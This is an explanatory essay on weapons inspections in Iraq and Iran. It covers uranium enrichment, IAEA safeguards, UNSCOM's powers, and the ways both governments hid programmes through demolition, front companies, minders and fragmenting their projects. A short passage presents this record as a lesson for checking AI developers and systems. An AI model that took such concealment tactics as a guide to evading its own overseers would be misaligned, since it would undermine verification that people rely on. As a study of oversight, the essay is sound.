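# Weapons inspections in Iraq and Iran, and what they show about checking AI

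## What the inspectors in Iraq and Iran were asked to do

In a weapons inspection, outsiders check whether a government holds or is making weapons that it has renounced or must give up. In Iraq, inspectors searched for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles from 1991 to 1998, and again from November 2002 to March 2003. In Iran, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks civilian nuclear work around the world, has tried since 2002 to establish whether a nuclear programme that the government describes as peaceful has hidden a military one.

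After Iraq invaded Kuwait and lost the war that followed, the UN Security Council ordered it to disarm under supervision. Iran, by contrast, had signed a treaty, and inspectors came on terms it had accepted in advance. In both countries, inspectors started with a declaration, the government's own account of its materials, sites and past work, and checked it. The hardest problem in both was undeclared sites, where relevant work went on but which the government had not reported.

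### Uranium, nerve agents and microbes

Natural uranium cannot produce a nuclear explosion. About seven of every 1,000 atoms are uranium-235, which can sustain a chain reaction, and nearly all the rest are uranium-238, which cannot. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235 by removing uranium-238. The two are almost identical chemically and differ in weight by little more than one per cent, so separating them is slow. A gas centrifuge, the machine Iran uses, spins a uranium gas at very high speed. The heavier molecules drift outward, leaving the gas near the axis very slightly richer in uranium-235. Because each centrifuge enriches the gas so little, plants link hundreds or thousands of them in cascades, with each stage feeding the next.

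Percentages give a misleading picture of how close a country is to weapons-grade uranium. Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026) lists three levels: 3.67 per cent, the ceiling in a 2015 nuclear deal; 60 per cent, the highest level in Iran's stock; and 90 per cent, roughly what a bomb needs. If a plant starts with the 1,000 atoms and loses none of the seven useful ones, it must remove about 809 of the others to reach 3.67 per cent. To reach 60 per cent it must remove some 179 more, which leaves about 12 atoms in all. To get from there to 90 per cent it has to remove only four. The effort of enrichment, as engineers measure it, falls in much the same way, so uranium at 60 per cent is, in practice, close to weapons grade.

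Making this material is the bottleneck for a bomb. The physics has been public for decades, and the simplest uranium design is so crude that the United States dropped one on Hiroshima without first testing the design. Producing the uranium for it took an industrial complex and a large part of the Manhattan Project's budget. The other route is plutonium, which forms in reactor fuel and which chemists must then separate from it, also in a large and distinctive plant. The IAEA therefore counts material, in units called significant quantities. One significant quantity is the approximate amount from which a state could make one bomb, which is 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* gives the agency's estimate that Iran held 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent before the strikes of June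 2025. That stock contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or a little over ten significant quantities.

Chemical and biological weapons have no such bottleneck. Several ingredients of mustard gas and nerve agents are also used in dyes, inks and pesticides, and a plant that makes those products can often make the weapons after some changes to its piping. Biological weapons are harder still to inspect for, because microbes multiply. A government that keeps a frozen vial and a fermenter can grow a new stock in weeks, so inspectors who count what it has today learn little about what it will have next month. They also can't rely on traces to settle the matter, as they can with uranium, because anthrax, for example, occurs naturally in soil.

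Equipment of this sort is called dual-use, and in practice its purpose is argued over in details. Iraq said that Al Hakam, a fermentation plant in the desert some 80 km from Baghdad, made animal feed and a bacterial pesticide. Tucker (1996) recounts in *Monitoring and Verification in a Noncooperative Environment* that inspectors noticed a drier on the pesticide line that could produce particles too fine to settle on crops, but the right size to hang in the air and lodge deep in a person's lungs. This was grounds for suspicion, not proof. Documents later confirmed the suspicion, and the inspectors blew up the plant in June 1996. Inspectors who enter an enrichment hall can tell what it is for without such analysis, but they still have to find the hall in the first place and learn how much it has made.

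### Safeguards before 1991, and Tuwaitha

Before 1991, no one had in practice asked the IAEA to find hidden plants. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, requires states without nuclear weapons to forgo them and to accept IAEA safeguards. These are a system of accounting, inspection and monitoring meant to show that nuclear material is not moved from civilian use into bombs. Iraq's safeguards agreement took effect in 1972 and Iran's in 1974.

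The system worked like an audit. A state declared its nuclear material and where it kept it. Inspectors visited those places and compared the operator's books with what they could count, weigh and sample. They left seals and cameras behind to maintain "continuity of knowledge", an unbroken record of where the material was and what people did with it between visits. Routine inspections gave them access only to agreed points inside a declared plant. A state did not have to report a new plant until 180 days before it brought in nuclear material, so a government could legally spend years building an enrichment hall without telling the agency. The agreements allowed "special inspections" at other places, but the agency had never used that clause to enter an undeclared site.

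The inspectors' task was modest because diplomats wrote the model agreement around 1970 with West Germany, Japan and other industrial countries in mind. These countries had large civilian nuclear industries and did not want inspectors moving freely through them. The diplomats worried mainly about a state secretly diverting material from its declared fuel cycle, and gave less thought to a state building a second, secret one.

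Iraq hid some of its nuclear work at a site that IAEA inspectors visited regularly. The Tuwaitha nuclear research centre, just outside Baghdad, held two research reactors, one Soviet-built and one French, and inspectors came about twice a year to check their fuel. In other buildings at the site, Iraqi scientists worked on several methods of enriching uranium, including the electromagnetic method that Iraq then took to full-scale plants elsewhere. They also made undeclared reactor fuel, irradiated it in the Soviet-built reactor that the agency was checking, and separated a few grams of plutonium from it.

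The agency correctly found that Iraq's declared fuel was where Iraq had said it was, as late as the autumn of 1990. The inspectors had checked what their mandate required, but this revealed very little about the weapons programme, which used other material in other rooms. Even the declared fuel was less safe than the audit results implied. After invading Kuwait, Iraq started a crash programme to extract the highly enriched uranium from this fuel for a single bomb, and meant to do so between two inspections. War interrupted the work. An audit every six months can show that fuel was present on the day of the visit, but a government willing to break with the inspectors could divert it before the next one.

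### The powers that the Security Council gave in Iraq

The cease-fire terms of April 1991 were much harsher. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 687 (1991)*, which was binding under the UN Charter, required Iraq to give up all chemical and biological weapons, all ballistic missiles with a range above 150 km, and anything usable for nuclear weapons, along with the laboratories and factories used to develop and make them. Iraq had fifteen days to declare everything covered by the resolution. Inspectors would then check the declaration, and they could also visit other sites they chose themselves.

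The Council split the work between two bodies. The new UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) handled the chemical, biological and missile programmes, and the IAEA handled the nuclear programme through a special unit called the Action Team. But only UNSCOM had the right to name additional sites, including nuclear ones, so the IAEA, whose safeguards Iraq had just evaded, could not choose an undeclared site on its own authority. Paragraph 22 of the resolution put pressure on Iraq to comply. The ban on Iraqi exports, mainly oil, would end once the Council agreed that Iraq had completed everything required of it, with no partial relief before then.

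Accounts differ on how much trouble the UN expected. The Council on Foreign Relations' backgrounder *Iraq* says the UN thought disarmament would go smoothly and finish quickly. Tucker, who served as an UNSCOM inspector and wrote while the commission was still at work, says officials expected an uncooperative and perhaps hostile host from the outset. The documents give some support to both accounts. Resolution 687 allowed 45 days to draw up a disarmament plan and 45 more to carry it out, which suggests that the UN expected a quick job of clearing weapons away. But the inspection rights that UN officials drafted a month later suggest that they expected to have to search for the weapons.

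The terms granting those rights were sent to Baghdad on 6 May 1991. Iraq rejected them as an infringement of its sovereignty, but signed eight days later under heavy pressure, including an implied threat of renewed force. According to Tucker, the inspectors could now visit any site in the country, declared or not, and Iraq had no right to refuse. They could make no-notice inspections, in which the inspected party learns the target only when the team arrives. They could also demand and keep documents, interview people, take photographs and samples, install cameras and other monitoring equipment, and survey the country from the air. Tucker called it the most intrusive international inspection regime yet put into practice.

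Iraq resisted the inspections from the start, and the Council repeated its demands in stronger terms for the rest of the year. *Security Council resolution 707 (1991)*, of 15 August, condemned Iraq's violations and demanded "full, final and complete disclosure" and immediate, unconditional and unrestricted access to any area, facility, equipment or record. It also confirmed the inspectors' right to fly aircraft and helicopters anywhere over Iraq. Three weeks later, according to UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events*, Iraq blocked the first team that planned to use helicopters. Later in September, Iraqi officials held IAEA inspectors in a car park for four days because the inspectors refused to hand back nuclear documents. The officials released them after the Council threatened enforcement.

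Resolution 715, which the UN Security Council passed on 11 October 1991, dealt with what would happen after Iraq's weapons were gone. It approved long-term plans for monitoring the factories and laboratories where Iraq might restart its programmes, asked for a way to track sensitive sales to Iraq, and left UNSCOM in charge of choosing sites and overflights. UNSCOM recorded that Iraq called the plans unlawful, and Iraq did not accept the resolution until November 1993. The inspectors now had three tasks: discovering the past programmes, destroying what remained of them, and watching for a revival. These were meant to be done in order, but they overlapped for years because Iraq kept admitting to things it had earlier denied.

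UNSCOM had a small headquarters in New York and borrowed weapons specialists from governments for two weeks or more. Their teams ranged from three people to over fifty, and Iraqi escorts accompanied them on every site visit and filmed their interviews. The specialists had orders not to take instructions from their own governments. Tucker, an insider, thought that national interests still influenced the judgement of many of them, perhaps without their noticing. Doubts about whom the inspectors really worked for later did UNSCOM serious damage. In December 1999 the Council replaced it with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), whose inspectors were UN employees. UNMOVIC inherited UNSCOM's powers, and in November 2002 the Council restated them in resolution 1441 and added a warning of "serious consequences".

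No inspectors have had broader rights on paper than those in Iraq. In practice, they could enter a site only if Iraqi guards let them in, and if the guards refused, access depended on how the Security Council responded. On 12 June 1996 the Council demanded immediate access to every site that UNSCOM named. According to UNSCOM, Iraq turned away another team the next day.

| Date | Iraq |
|---|---|
| 3 April 1991 | Security Council adopts resolution 687; Iraq accepts it on 6 April |
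| 18 April 1991 | First declaration: some chemical weapons, 53 long-range missiles, no biological programme |
| 14 May 1991 | Iraq agrees to the inspectors' rights |
| June 1991 | UNSCOM begins inspections; Iraq moves nuclear equipment away from inspectors |
| 15 August 1991 | Resolution 707 demands full disclosure and unrestricted access |
| September 1991 | Four-day car-park stand-off over nuclear documents |
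| 11 October 1991 | Resolution 715 approves long-term monitoring |
| November 1993 | Iraq accepts resolution 715 |
| October 1994 | UNSCOM calls its monitoring system provisionally operational |
| 1 July 1995 | Iraq first admits an offensive biological weapons programme |
| August 1995 | Hussein Kamel, who had run the weapons programmes, defects to Jordan |
| June 1996 | UNSCOM destroys Al Hakam; Iraq refuses access to other sites |
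| November 1997 | Iraq orders American inspectors out |
| August–December 1998 | Iraq halts cooperation; inspectors leave; the US and Britain bomb Iraq |
| 17 December 1999 | Resolution 1284 replaces UNSCOM with UNMOVIC |
| November 2002 | Resolution 1441; inspections resume |
| March 2003 | Inspectors leave; US-led invasion |
| 2003–2004 | The Iraq Survey Group, a US-led search body, finds no stockpiles of banned weapons |
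| June 2007 | Security Council ends UNMOVIC's mandate |

### Iran: access by agreement

Iran was not under a cease-fire agreement, so when an exile group named two undeclared nuclear sites there in August 2002, the IAEA had only the standing rights in Iran's 1974 safeguards agreement. It could inspect declared nuclear material and the plants that held it. For almost anything else, such as access to a military base, a visit to a workshop that made centrifuge parts or an interview with a scientist, it had to ask Iran, which could bargain over the date, the building and the conditions.

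By then the agency had adopted measures to address what its inspectors had missed at Tuwaitha. In 1992 its board told states to report new plants as soon as they decided to build them, though Iran refused this change until 2003. The agency also began using environmental sampling, in which inspectors wipe surfaces with cloth swabs and laboratories check the swabs for microscopic particles that reveal past work with uranium or plutonium. The largest step was the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that the IAEA's board approved in May 1997 and that each state may choose to add to its safeguards agreement.

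The protocol expanded both what states must declare and where inspectors can go. A state that applies it must report its uranium mines, its fuel-cycle research even when no nuclear material is involved, its factories that make centrifuge components, and the use of every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can ask to see any of these places, normally with 24 hours' notice. If they are already at a nuclear site and want to see another building there, the notice can be two hours or less. Under these rules, an inspector at Tuwaitha could have asked to see other buildings in the compound.

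The protocol is much weaker at places the state has not declared. The agency can ask to take environmental samples there, but a state that says it cannot provide access need only make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency by other means, for instance at a neighbouring location. The state may also shield commercial secrets and other sensitive information during a visit. The Additional Protocol gives the agency nothing close to the powers of UNSCOM, which could order a factory's workers to stay put while its helicopters watched the perimeter.

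The Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, is voluntary, and Iran has applied it only during two periods. Iran signed it in December 2003, after its undeclared enrichment work had been exposed, and behaved as if the protocol were in force until February 2006, when the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council. It applied the protocol again from January 2016 as part of the 2015 deal, and stopped in February 2021, after the United States had left the deal and restored its own sanctions. The Iranian parliament never ratified the protocol. Tehran could therefore offer the wider access when relations were improving and withdraw it when they soured, and inspectors lacked that access in the years when outsiders most wanted them to have it.

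The older obligation to admit inspectors to declared plants has stayed in force throughout. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, called access "Iran's legal obligation" in October 2026. Iran answers that the Israeli and American strikes on its plants have changed the situation. Its ambassador to the agency told the board in September that safe access to the damaged sites was "materially impossible", according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

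The last entries in the table below come from press reports, chiefly Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) and The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026). Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) points out that the IAEA's own report of November 2026 is confidential, and describes the new plant at Isfahan that inspectors never reached.

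| Date | Iran |
|---|---|
| 1970, 1974 | Iran joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty; its safeguards agreement takes effect |
| August 2002 | Exile group names undeclared sites at Natanz and Arak |
| December 2003 | Iran signs the Additional Protocol and applies it without ratifying |
| February 2006 | IAEA board reports Iran to the Security Council; Iran stops applying the protocol |
| 2006–2010 | Security Council imposes successive rounds of sanctions |
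| September 2009 | The US, Britain and France reveal a second enrichment plant, at Fordow |
| July 2015 | Nuclear deal caps enrichment at 3.67 per cent |
| January 2016 | Deal takes effect; Iran applies the protocol again |
| May 2018 | The US leaves the deal |
| February 2021 | Iran stops applying the protocol |
| 12 June 2025 | IAEA board finds Iran in non-compliance over uranium traces at undeclared sites; Iran declares a new enrichment plant at Isfahan |
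| 13 June 2025 | Israel begins bombing, and the US soon joins; inspectors lose access to the plants hit |
| September 2025 | UN sanctions return |
| 28 February 2026 | A second war begins |
| June 2026 | IAEA board tells Iran to declare its remaining enriched uranium |
| 9 September 2026 | Board reports Iran to the Security Council by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions |
| 19 November 2026 | Western powers press for access; Bushehr power plant is the only site that inspectors visited in the latest quarter |
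| 29 November 2026 | Iran's nuclear chief says the IAEA cannot demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes |

Sources disagree about one date in this table, that of the finding of Iran's non-compliance. The Arms Control Association puts it in June 2026, after the strikes, and gives Iran's refusal of access as the reason. The Straits Times, which carries a Reuters report, and ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026) both date it to 12 June 2025, the day before the bombing began. The earlier date is almost certainly right, because Reuters describes the resolution of June 2026 separately, as a demand that Iran account for its stocks. This means Iran's dispute with the inspectors over undeclared sites was already a formal breach before the strikes.

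People concerned with AI look to this record because a scheme for checking AI developers or AI systems is of little use if it works only on those who cooperate. In Iraq and Iran, inspection agencies faced governments that resisted them for years.

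## How Iraq and Iran hid their programmes

Outsiders can learn about a secret weapons programme by photographing it from above, tracing its purchases, visiting its buildings or questioning the people who work there. Iraq took measures against all four methods between the early 1980s and the mid-1990s, and Iran used several of the same measures. A measure that works against one method often does nothing against another. Leaving a plant unfenced, for example, can mislead an analyst studying photographs but not an inspector inside the plant.

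### Satellites: Tarmiya and Fordow

Iraq enriched uranium mainly by a method that most experts regarded as obsolete. It used machines called calutrons, which send a beam of electrically charged uranium atoms through a strong magnetic field that bends the beam into a curve. Uranium-235 atoms are lighter than uranium-238 atoms, so they bend slightly more sharply and land in a separate collector. After a half-circle with a radius of one metre, the two beams are about 13 mm apart. American engineers built calutrons for the Manhattan Project in the 1940s and largely abandoned them after the war, because they use a great deal of electricity and produce little enriched uranium.

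The obscurity of its enrichment technology helped Iraq hide its programme. According to Tucker, nearly all American photo-interpreters were unfamiliar with the technology, and Iraqi engineers studied enrichment plants abroad so that they could leave out the features that would identify their own. The engineers also knew roughly what satellites could see, because the United States had shared satellite pictures with Baghdad during the Iran-Iraq war of the 1980s.

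The main calutron plant, at Tarmiya on the Tigris, 45 km north of Baghdad, looked unimportant. It had no security fence because it stood inside a much larger military zone that already kept people out. Analysts saw no power supply either, because a 30-kilovolt cable ran underground from a substation several kilometres away, which Tucker rates at 150 megawatts. *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, by Davis and Kay, describes the same cable but also puts a 175-megawatt substation on the site itself. Both men inspected Iraq in 1991, and if they are right, Iraq hid the electricity less well than Tucker suggests. The plant's designers took more care with the exhaust, having it filtered three times so that no traces of uranium would escape.

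This disguise held through more than four years of construction, then failed by chance. Early in the 1991 war, an American plane diverted from another mission fired a few rockets at the largest building. Reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people carrying equipment out, so the Americans concluded that the site mattered and bombed it heavily. They still thought it was a centrifuge or missile plant, but the first inspectors ruled out both in May 1991. A defector then said he had been an electrical engineer in a huge electromagnetic project, and some large saucer-shaped objects that had puzzled photo-interpreters turned out to be the magnets. Iraq admitted the programme on 7 July. It had first declared the plant's unfinished twin, at Ash Sharqat, as a plastic-coating works, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS).

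Tarmiya might not have stayed hidden much longer even without the war. *Uranium Signatures*, a technical note on detecting enrichment, points out that the plant's waste heat might well have been observable once the plant was operating. Only eight of the 70 separators planned for the main building were running when the war began, so Iraq never had to hide the plant at full power.

Iran put its second enrichment plant, at Fordow near Qom, in tunnels under a mountain. A satellite can photograph tunnel entrances and excavated rock, but not what engineers install inside. The IAEA later reviewed commercial satellite images of the site and found that construction had taken place between 2002 and 2004 and resumed in 2006, but an arms depot could have looked much the same. On 21 September 2009 Iran told the agency in a short letter that it was building a new plant. Four days later the United States,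 Britain and France announced that they had known about it for some time. Inspectors visited in October and found halls designed for about 3,000 centrifuges, with none yet installed.

Iran said it had chosen the Fordow site in the second half of 2007 as a backup in case its main plant at Natanz was bombed, and that it had reported Fordow early under the old 180-day rule. The IAEA replied that Iran had accepted a stricter rule in 2003 and could not drop it on its own, as it had tried to do in March 2007. American officials argued that 3,000 centrifuges were far too few to fuel a power station but enough to make material for about one bomb a year. The bombing of 2025 showed that Iran's fear of attack was well founded, and that fear explains why it built the plant inside a mountain. It explains the plant's size less well, because such a small backup could preserve Iran's enrichment skills but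 could not keep a reactor fuelled.

The tunnels hid the plant from inspectors for two or three years, until foreign intelligence agencies exposed it, and the rock still protected it from bombs after that. Iran has made little effort to make another tunnel complex, under Mount Kolang Gaz La, look harmless. Iraq had left out a security perimeter at Tarmiya, but the Washington Times (2025) reported that the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, had seen a new one going up around the mountain in satellite images.

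### Trade records: rough castings and front companies

When Iraq began buying parts for its calutrons in 1982, it could not make most of them itself. A finished magnet was about 5.5 metres across with its coil and weighed over 50 tonnes. Iraqi buyers therefore ordered the iron in a rough shape that revealed little about its purpose, and a factory in Iraq machined it into its final shape.

*EMIS Procurement*, a history in the Institute for Science and International Security's Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks, describes two orders placed with one west European foundry. An Iraqi state electrical company ordered six pieces directly. At about the same time, another European firm ordered 28, of which six were identical to the Iraqi pieces and twelve were halves of the same design. All the pieces were for Tarmiya. A clerk comparing the two orders might have wondered about the match,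 but there was no mention of uranium in either.

The power supplies were harder to disguise. Tarmiya needed almost 1,500 high-voltage units, and so few companies make them that one large order would have attracted attention. Iraq bought about 40 from seven makers and copied several of the designs. An American company sold it six of these for about $1 million. An Iraqi government office signed a letter saying that the six were for radio-frequency generators, heating equipment and testing, and the company accepted this as consistent with the general specifications. Five of them had the very steady voltage that calutrons require.

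Iraq hid the purpose of the Tarmiya site even from the Yugoslav state company that built it, telling the company that the site would make heavy military equipment. The company's engineers drew the plans in an Iraqi office and could not take them away or re-enter a building after handing it over. They noticed that their Iraqi supervisor kept having to consult someone else, and wrongly concluded that a western European firm was secretly supplying the technology. Later, an engineer from the calutron programme posed as the supervisor and dealt with them directly.

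No supplier or government recognised the deception before a UN embargo stopped the purchases in August 1990. Inspectors worked it out afterwards, partly by comparing the foundry's drawing of the rough iron with the Iraqi drawing of the finished magnet. Iraq succeeded partly because it was careful, but also because no country restricted exports of calutron parts in the 1980s, so customs officials had little reason to look at them. Iraq also obtained restricted goods for a parallel centrifuge programme by buying through shell companies and third countries. The goods included special steel for rotors and machines supplied with fittings for making rotors. Davis and Kay quote the inspectors' judgement that some manufacturers may not have known that Iraq was the customer, but that the intermediaries certainly did.

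Iran also began with secret purchases. In 1987 it acquired centrifuge drawings and parts from the black-market network of the Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan, and in 1991 it imported uranium from China without telling the IAEA. Between 1999 and 2002 its engineers used a little of that uranium to test centrifuges at a Tehran workshop called Kalaye Electric. When the exile group exposed Natanz in August 2002, Iran had kept its centrifuge work secret for about 17 years.

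The Iranian government said it had needed secrecy because American pressure would have blocked open purchases, and that it had not yet been obliged to report Natanz. The argument has some force for the buildings and centrifuge parts, since Iran had not then accepted the wider reporting rules. It fails for the uranium, because Iran's safeguards agreement required it to report the import and the tests. The IAEA established in 2003 that it had reported neither.

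### Visits: demolition, fresh soil and trucks

Once inspectors could go anywhere in Iraq, its government tried to make sure they found nothing. In the spring of 1991 Iraqi crews stripped equipment from the nuclear centre at Tuwaitha, knocked down selected buildings and bulldozed rubble into others. They flattened the hall where scientists had tested calutrons and spread earth over the ground. At other nuclear sites they poured concrete over telltale features and painted floors to defeat sampling.

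Iraq also destroyed evidence at Salman Pak, a biological research laboratory, two weeks before the first biological inspection team came in August 1991. Iraqi crews pulled down several important buildings that had survived the war undamaged. The buildings had housed fermenters, a small incinerator and a steel chamber for experiments with inhaled germs. The crews crushed the chamber and left it at a dump several kilometres away, then bulldozed the site, covered it with fresh soil and burned the papers. Iraqi officials told the inspectors that the bombing had destroyed all the documents.

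Demolishing a site looks suspicious, but it can permanently destroy evidence of exactly what was done there. At Tuwaitha, demolition hid the calutrons for only weeks, because other people knew about them and the magnets still existed. But inspectors could not determine how far Iraq had got with a chemical method of enrichment, because the crews had completely destroyed the laboratory. For almost four years after clearing Salman Pak, Iraq continued to deny that it had ever had an offensive biological programme.

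Iraq moved some of its equipment around because it wanted to keep it. In May and June 1991 observers watched crews repeatedly bury large metal discs, dig them up and drive them elsewhere. On 23 June inspectors photographed crates through the fence of a military site at Abu Ghraib, but guards kept them out for three days, and by then the site was empty. On 28 June they arrived without warning at a second compound, at Fallujah. The guards refused them entry but let some of them climb a water tower, where they saw about 100 trucks leaving through the back. Inspectors drove round the compound, caught up with the convoy and photographed it while Iraqi security men fired shots. When the UN demanded to see the trucks, Iraq assembled a different convoy and let the inspectors spend two days examining it. Nine days after the chase, Iraq declared its enrichment programmes.

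Iraq could hide equipment by moving it for much longer when nobody was following the trucks. Before UNSCOM arrived in 1991, Iraq removed 197 pieces of glass equipment from its main chemical weapons plant, then moved them between sites in Baghdad in shipping containers until 1996, according to UNSCOM's report in the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 January 1999* (1999). Iraq also hid work inside factories that inspectors already visited, as it had at Tuwaitha before the war. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Iraq Concealment* (2008), which reproduces an UNSCOM account from the late 1990s, describes a secret effort in 1993 and 1994 to copy the gyroscopes that guide Scud missiles, using staff and buildings that UNSCOM was monitoring.

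Iran's first attempt at a clean-up failed. In 2003 it delayed IAEA sampling at Kalaye Electric for several months while it renovated the workshop. Inspectors who took swabs in August still found particles of enriched uranium, and in October Iran admitted testing centrifuges there.

Iran was more thorough at Lavisan-Shian, a military site in Tehran that had housed the Physics Research Centre. Satellite pictures show large buildings there in August 2003 and bare, scraped ground by March 2004. Iran said that the defence ministry had had to return the land to the city after a dispute, and that the centre had worked on protection against nuclear attacks and accidents. Inspectors took soil samples in June 2004 and found no nuclear material, but warned that the demolition would have made traces very hard to detect. They later traced equipment connected with the centre's former head to a university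 and found a few particles of highly enriched uranium on it.

A land dispute could explain why the buildings at Lavisan-Shian were demolished, but not what people had done inside them. Israel later seized part of Iran's nuclear archive, which gave the IAEA new leads. In 2022 the agency concluded that Iran had worked on a disc of undeclared uranium metal at the site in 2003, and in 2025 it judged that the site had been part of an undeclared nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s. Although suspicion arose within months, the demolition helped delay a formal finding for almost two decades.

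### Questioning: minders and feigned incompetence

Iraq controlled what people at inspected sites told the inspectors. At most sites UNSCOM could interview only a few senior engineers and technicians. Government escorts, known as minders, sometimes stopped other workers from answering questions. They also pressed workers who knew some English to use an interpreter, which slowed the conversation and gave everyone time to think. Officials who spoke fluent English on other occasions claimed not to understand it.

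Tucker also says that Iraqi engineers whose plants were sophisticated and well maintained often pretended to be poorly trained and equipped, so that inspectors would expect less of them. He thought they were exploiting Western stereotypes about Arab technical incompetence. Inspectors also tended to assume that Iraq would follow Western safety standards. Al Hakam, the supposed feed and pesticide plant, had none of the sealed rooms and filters that protect workers from dangerous microbes, so many inspectors concluded that nobody could have made biological weapons there. Iraq later confessed that it had produced thousands of litres of anthrax spores and botulinum toxin there, and had accepted the risk to its workers.

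These methods protected Iraq's biological programme until 1995. UNSCOM's interviewers repeatedly questioned the same officials about inconsistencies, and even well-coached witnesses sometimes revealed something by mistake. But interviews worked best when the questioners already had evidence from elsewhere, such as a supplier's records. Tucker adds that early success made Iraqi officials careless, and that they stopped preparing convincing stories.

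Iran had no cease-fire terms to obey, so it could turn down requests for interviews. The IAEA asked for years to interview Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the former head of the Physics Research Centre, and Iran refused. Assassins killed him near Tehran in November 2020, before the agency had spoken to him.

### Who gave the orders

Crews cleared sites all over Iraq within a few weeks, so someone must have been directing them. After Hussein Kamel, the head of Iraq's weapons programmes, defected in August 1995, the government said that he had arranged the concealment, but its own documents contradicted this. Iraq then handed over a document dated 4 April 1991, the day after the Security Council passed resolution 687. In it, a "high-level Committee" told the staff of Al Atheer, the plant where Iraq was designing a bomb, how to hide their work. Iraq admitted in 1996 that it had set up another senior committee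 on 30 June 1991, two days after the convoy chase, under Tariq Aziz, a deputy prime minister. That committee decided to declare the nuclear programme. UNSCOM understood that it had also ordered the secret destruction of other weapons that summer, which later made Iraq's claims hard to check.

UNSCOM also learned that the Special Republican Guard had helped hide equipment. In July 1991 one of its officers, Major Izzadin al-Majid, received orders to use his villa outside Baghdad to store machinery for making Scud engines. The Guard collected it in March 1992. When UNSCOM asked about this, Iraq said the machinery came from about ten truckloads that it had taken to a dry riverbed near Tikrit to blow up. But UNSCOM had evidence that more than 100 vehicles had been there and had dispersed before any explosions. It never found out what most of them had carried.

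UNSCOM concluded from this that the Special Security Organization, the agency that protected Saddam Hussein and his government, had played a "major, if not leading" role in hiding the weapons in 1991. The evidence was indirect. UNSCOM had learned, for instance, that convoys under Special Security's control could pass checkpoints without papers, which would explain why moving so many trucks had left no records. Iraq denied that the organization was involved and admitted only that parts of the Special Republican Guard had played a minor role.

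UNSCOM's picture of the concealment system changed over time. Early in 1997 a report by the Washington Institute, a think tank, described the Special Republican Guard as the body that oversaw concealment. In June 1998 UNSCOM's chairman gave concealment its own part of a briefing to the Security Council (Butler 1998, *Amb. Richard Butler's Presentation to the UN Security Council*). In September 1998 a second Washington Institute report said that UNSCOM had traced the decision to conceal to Saddam, and that his secretariat directed four services, including Special Security and the Special Republican Guard.

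UNSCOM was right that the government had organized the concealment. According to its January 1999 report, Iraq acknowledged deciding in 1991 to limit its disclosures so that it could keep substantial weapons and capabilities. UNSCOM was also right that some deception continued after Kamel's defection. In November 1995 it learned of a secret attempt to buy missile guidance equipment abroad, although Iraq said it had stopped hiding things that year. By 1998 UNSCOM also suspected that the concealment system was still protecting hidden weapons, but the Iraq Survey Group found no stockpiles after the 2003 invasion. Some of the behaviour that looked like weapons concealment probably had another purpose, because the services that had hidden weapons in 1991 also guarded the president and had reasons to keep foreigners out of his compounds whatever was inside. The lack of stockpiles in 2003 does not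 show how large a part Special Security had played in 1991.

Iran hid its weapons project mainly by breaking it up. The IAEA concluded in 2015 that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to building a bomb until the end of 2003. The main part was the Amad Plan, led by Fakhrizadeh. According to the agency's 2011 report, after the leadership halted the work, staff stayed on to write up their results and then cleaned or disposed of equipment and workplaces. Some of them moved to universities and other defence bodies, where research on explosives or neutrons could have a civilian purpose. Inspectors no longer had a single organization to look for. Iran has always denied that a coordinated weapons programme existed and called the documents describing one forgeries.

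The IAEA found that Iran's work on a bomb had not gone beyond feasibility studies and acquiring certain technical skills, and it saw no credible sign of such work after 2009. Iran could have given up building a bomb, or it could have been preserving the knowledge to build one later. Its leaders may have intended both. Because Iran broke up the project and refused to discuss it, the IAEA lacked a full account for more than a decade.

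### What concealment cost

Davis and Kay estimate that Iraq spent the equivalent of $5–10 billion on its secret nuclear programme between 1981 and 1991, and employed about 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers. By Iraq's own figures, Tarmiya produced about 600 grams of uranium enriched to an average of 4 per cent. This uranium contained about 24 grams of uranium-235, roughly a thousandth of a significant quantity.

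Secrecy slowed Iraq's programme, though Iraq would have struggled even in the open and its invasion of Kuwait cut the work short. Iraqi scientists told inspectors that they had decided against gaseous diffusion, the method behind most American enrichment in the Cold War, partly because the necessary purchases would have attracted attention. Iraq also tried to make for itself what it did not want to be seen buying in bulk, but no Iraqi foundry could make soft iron good enough for the magnets until June 1990, eight years after Iraq's purchases began. Even so, Davis and Kay judged that Iraq had been 18 to 30 months from having enough material for a bomb.

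The ban on Iraq's oil exports stayed in force after 1991, and by early 1997 Iraq had given up more than $100 billion in oil revenue, according to the Washington Institute. Hiding its weapons programmes was only one cause of that loss, since the United States wanted the embargo to stay until Iraq had also met all of the UN's other demands.

Secrecy mainly limited the scale of Iran's work. Iran planned more than 50,000 centrifuges for Natanz, which it eventually had to declare, but only about 3,000 for Fordow, which it had hoped to keep secret for longer. Its secret tests at Kalaye Electric used less than 2 kg of uranium gas. All of its known stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent came from plants it had declared to the IAEA.

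## Checking a declaration against records, quantities and samples

Inspectors in Iraq and Iran caught several false declarations by checking them against records, quantities and samples, while officials still insisted that they had told the truth. A government hiding a weapons programme can clear its buildings and coach its staff, but it has much less control over a foreign supplier's invoices or the dust that years of work leave in a machine. It also has to make its figures add up, which is hard when some are false.

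### Cheat and retreat

In 1991 the Security Council demanded "full, final and complete" disclosure from Iraq. Iraq then issued a series of declarations under that title, each replacing an earlier one. It called its last declaration, in December 2002, "currently accurate, full and complete". UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned*, written in 2007, describes the early declarations as scant, incomplete and often false or misleading.

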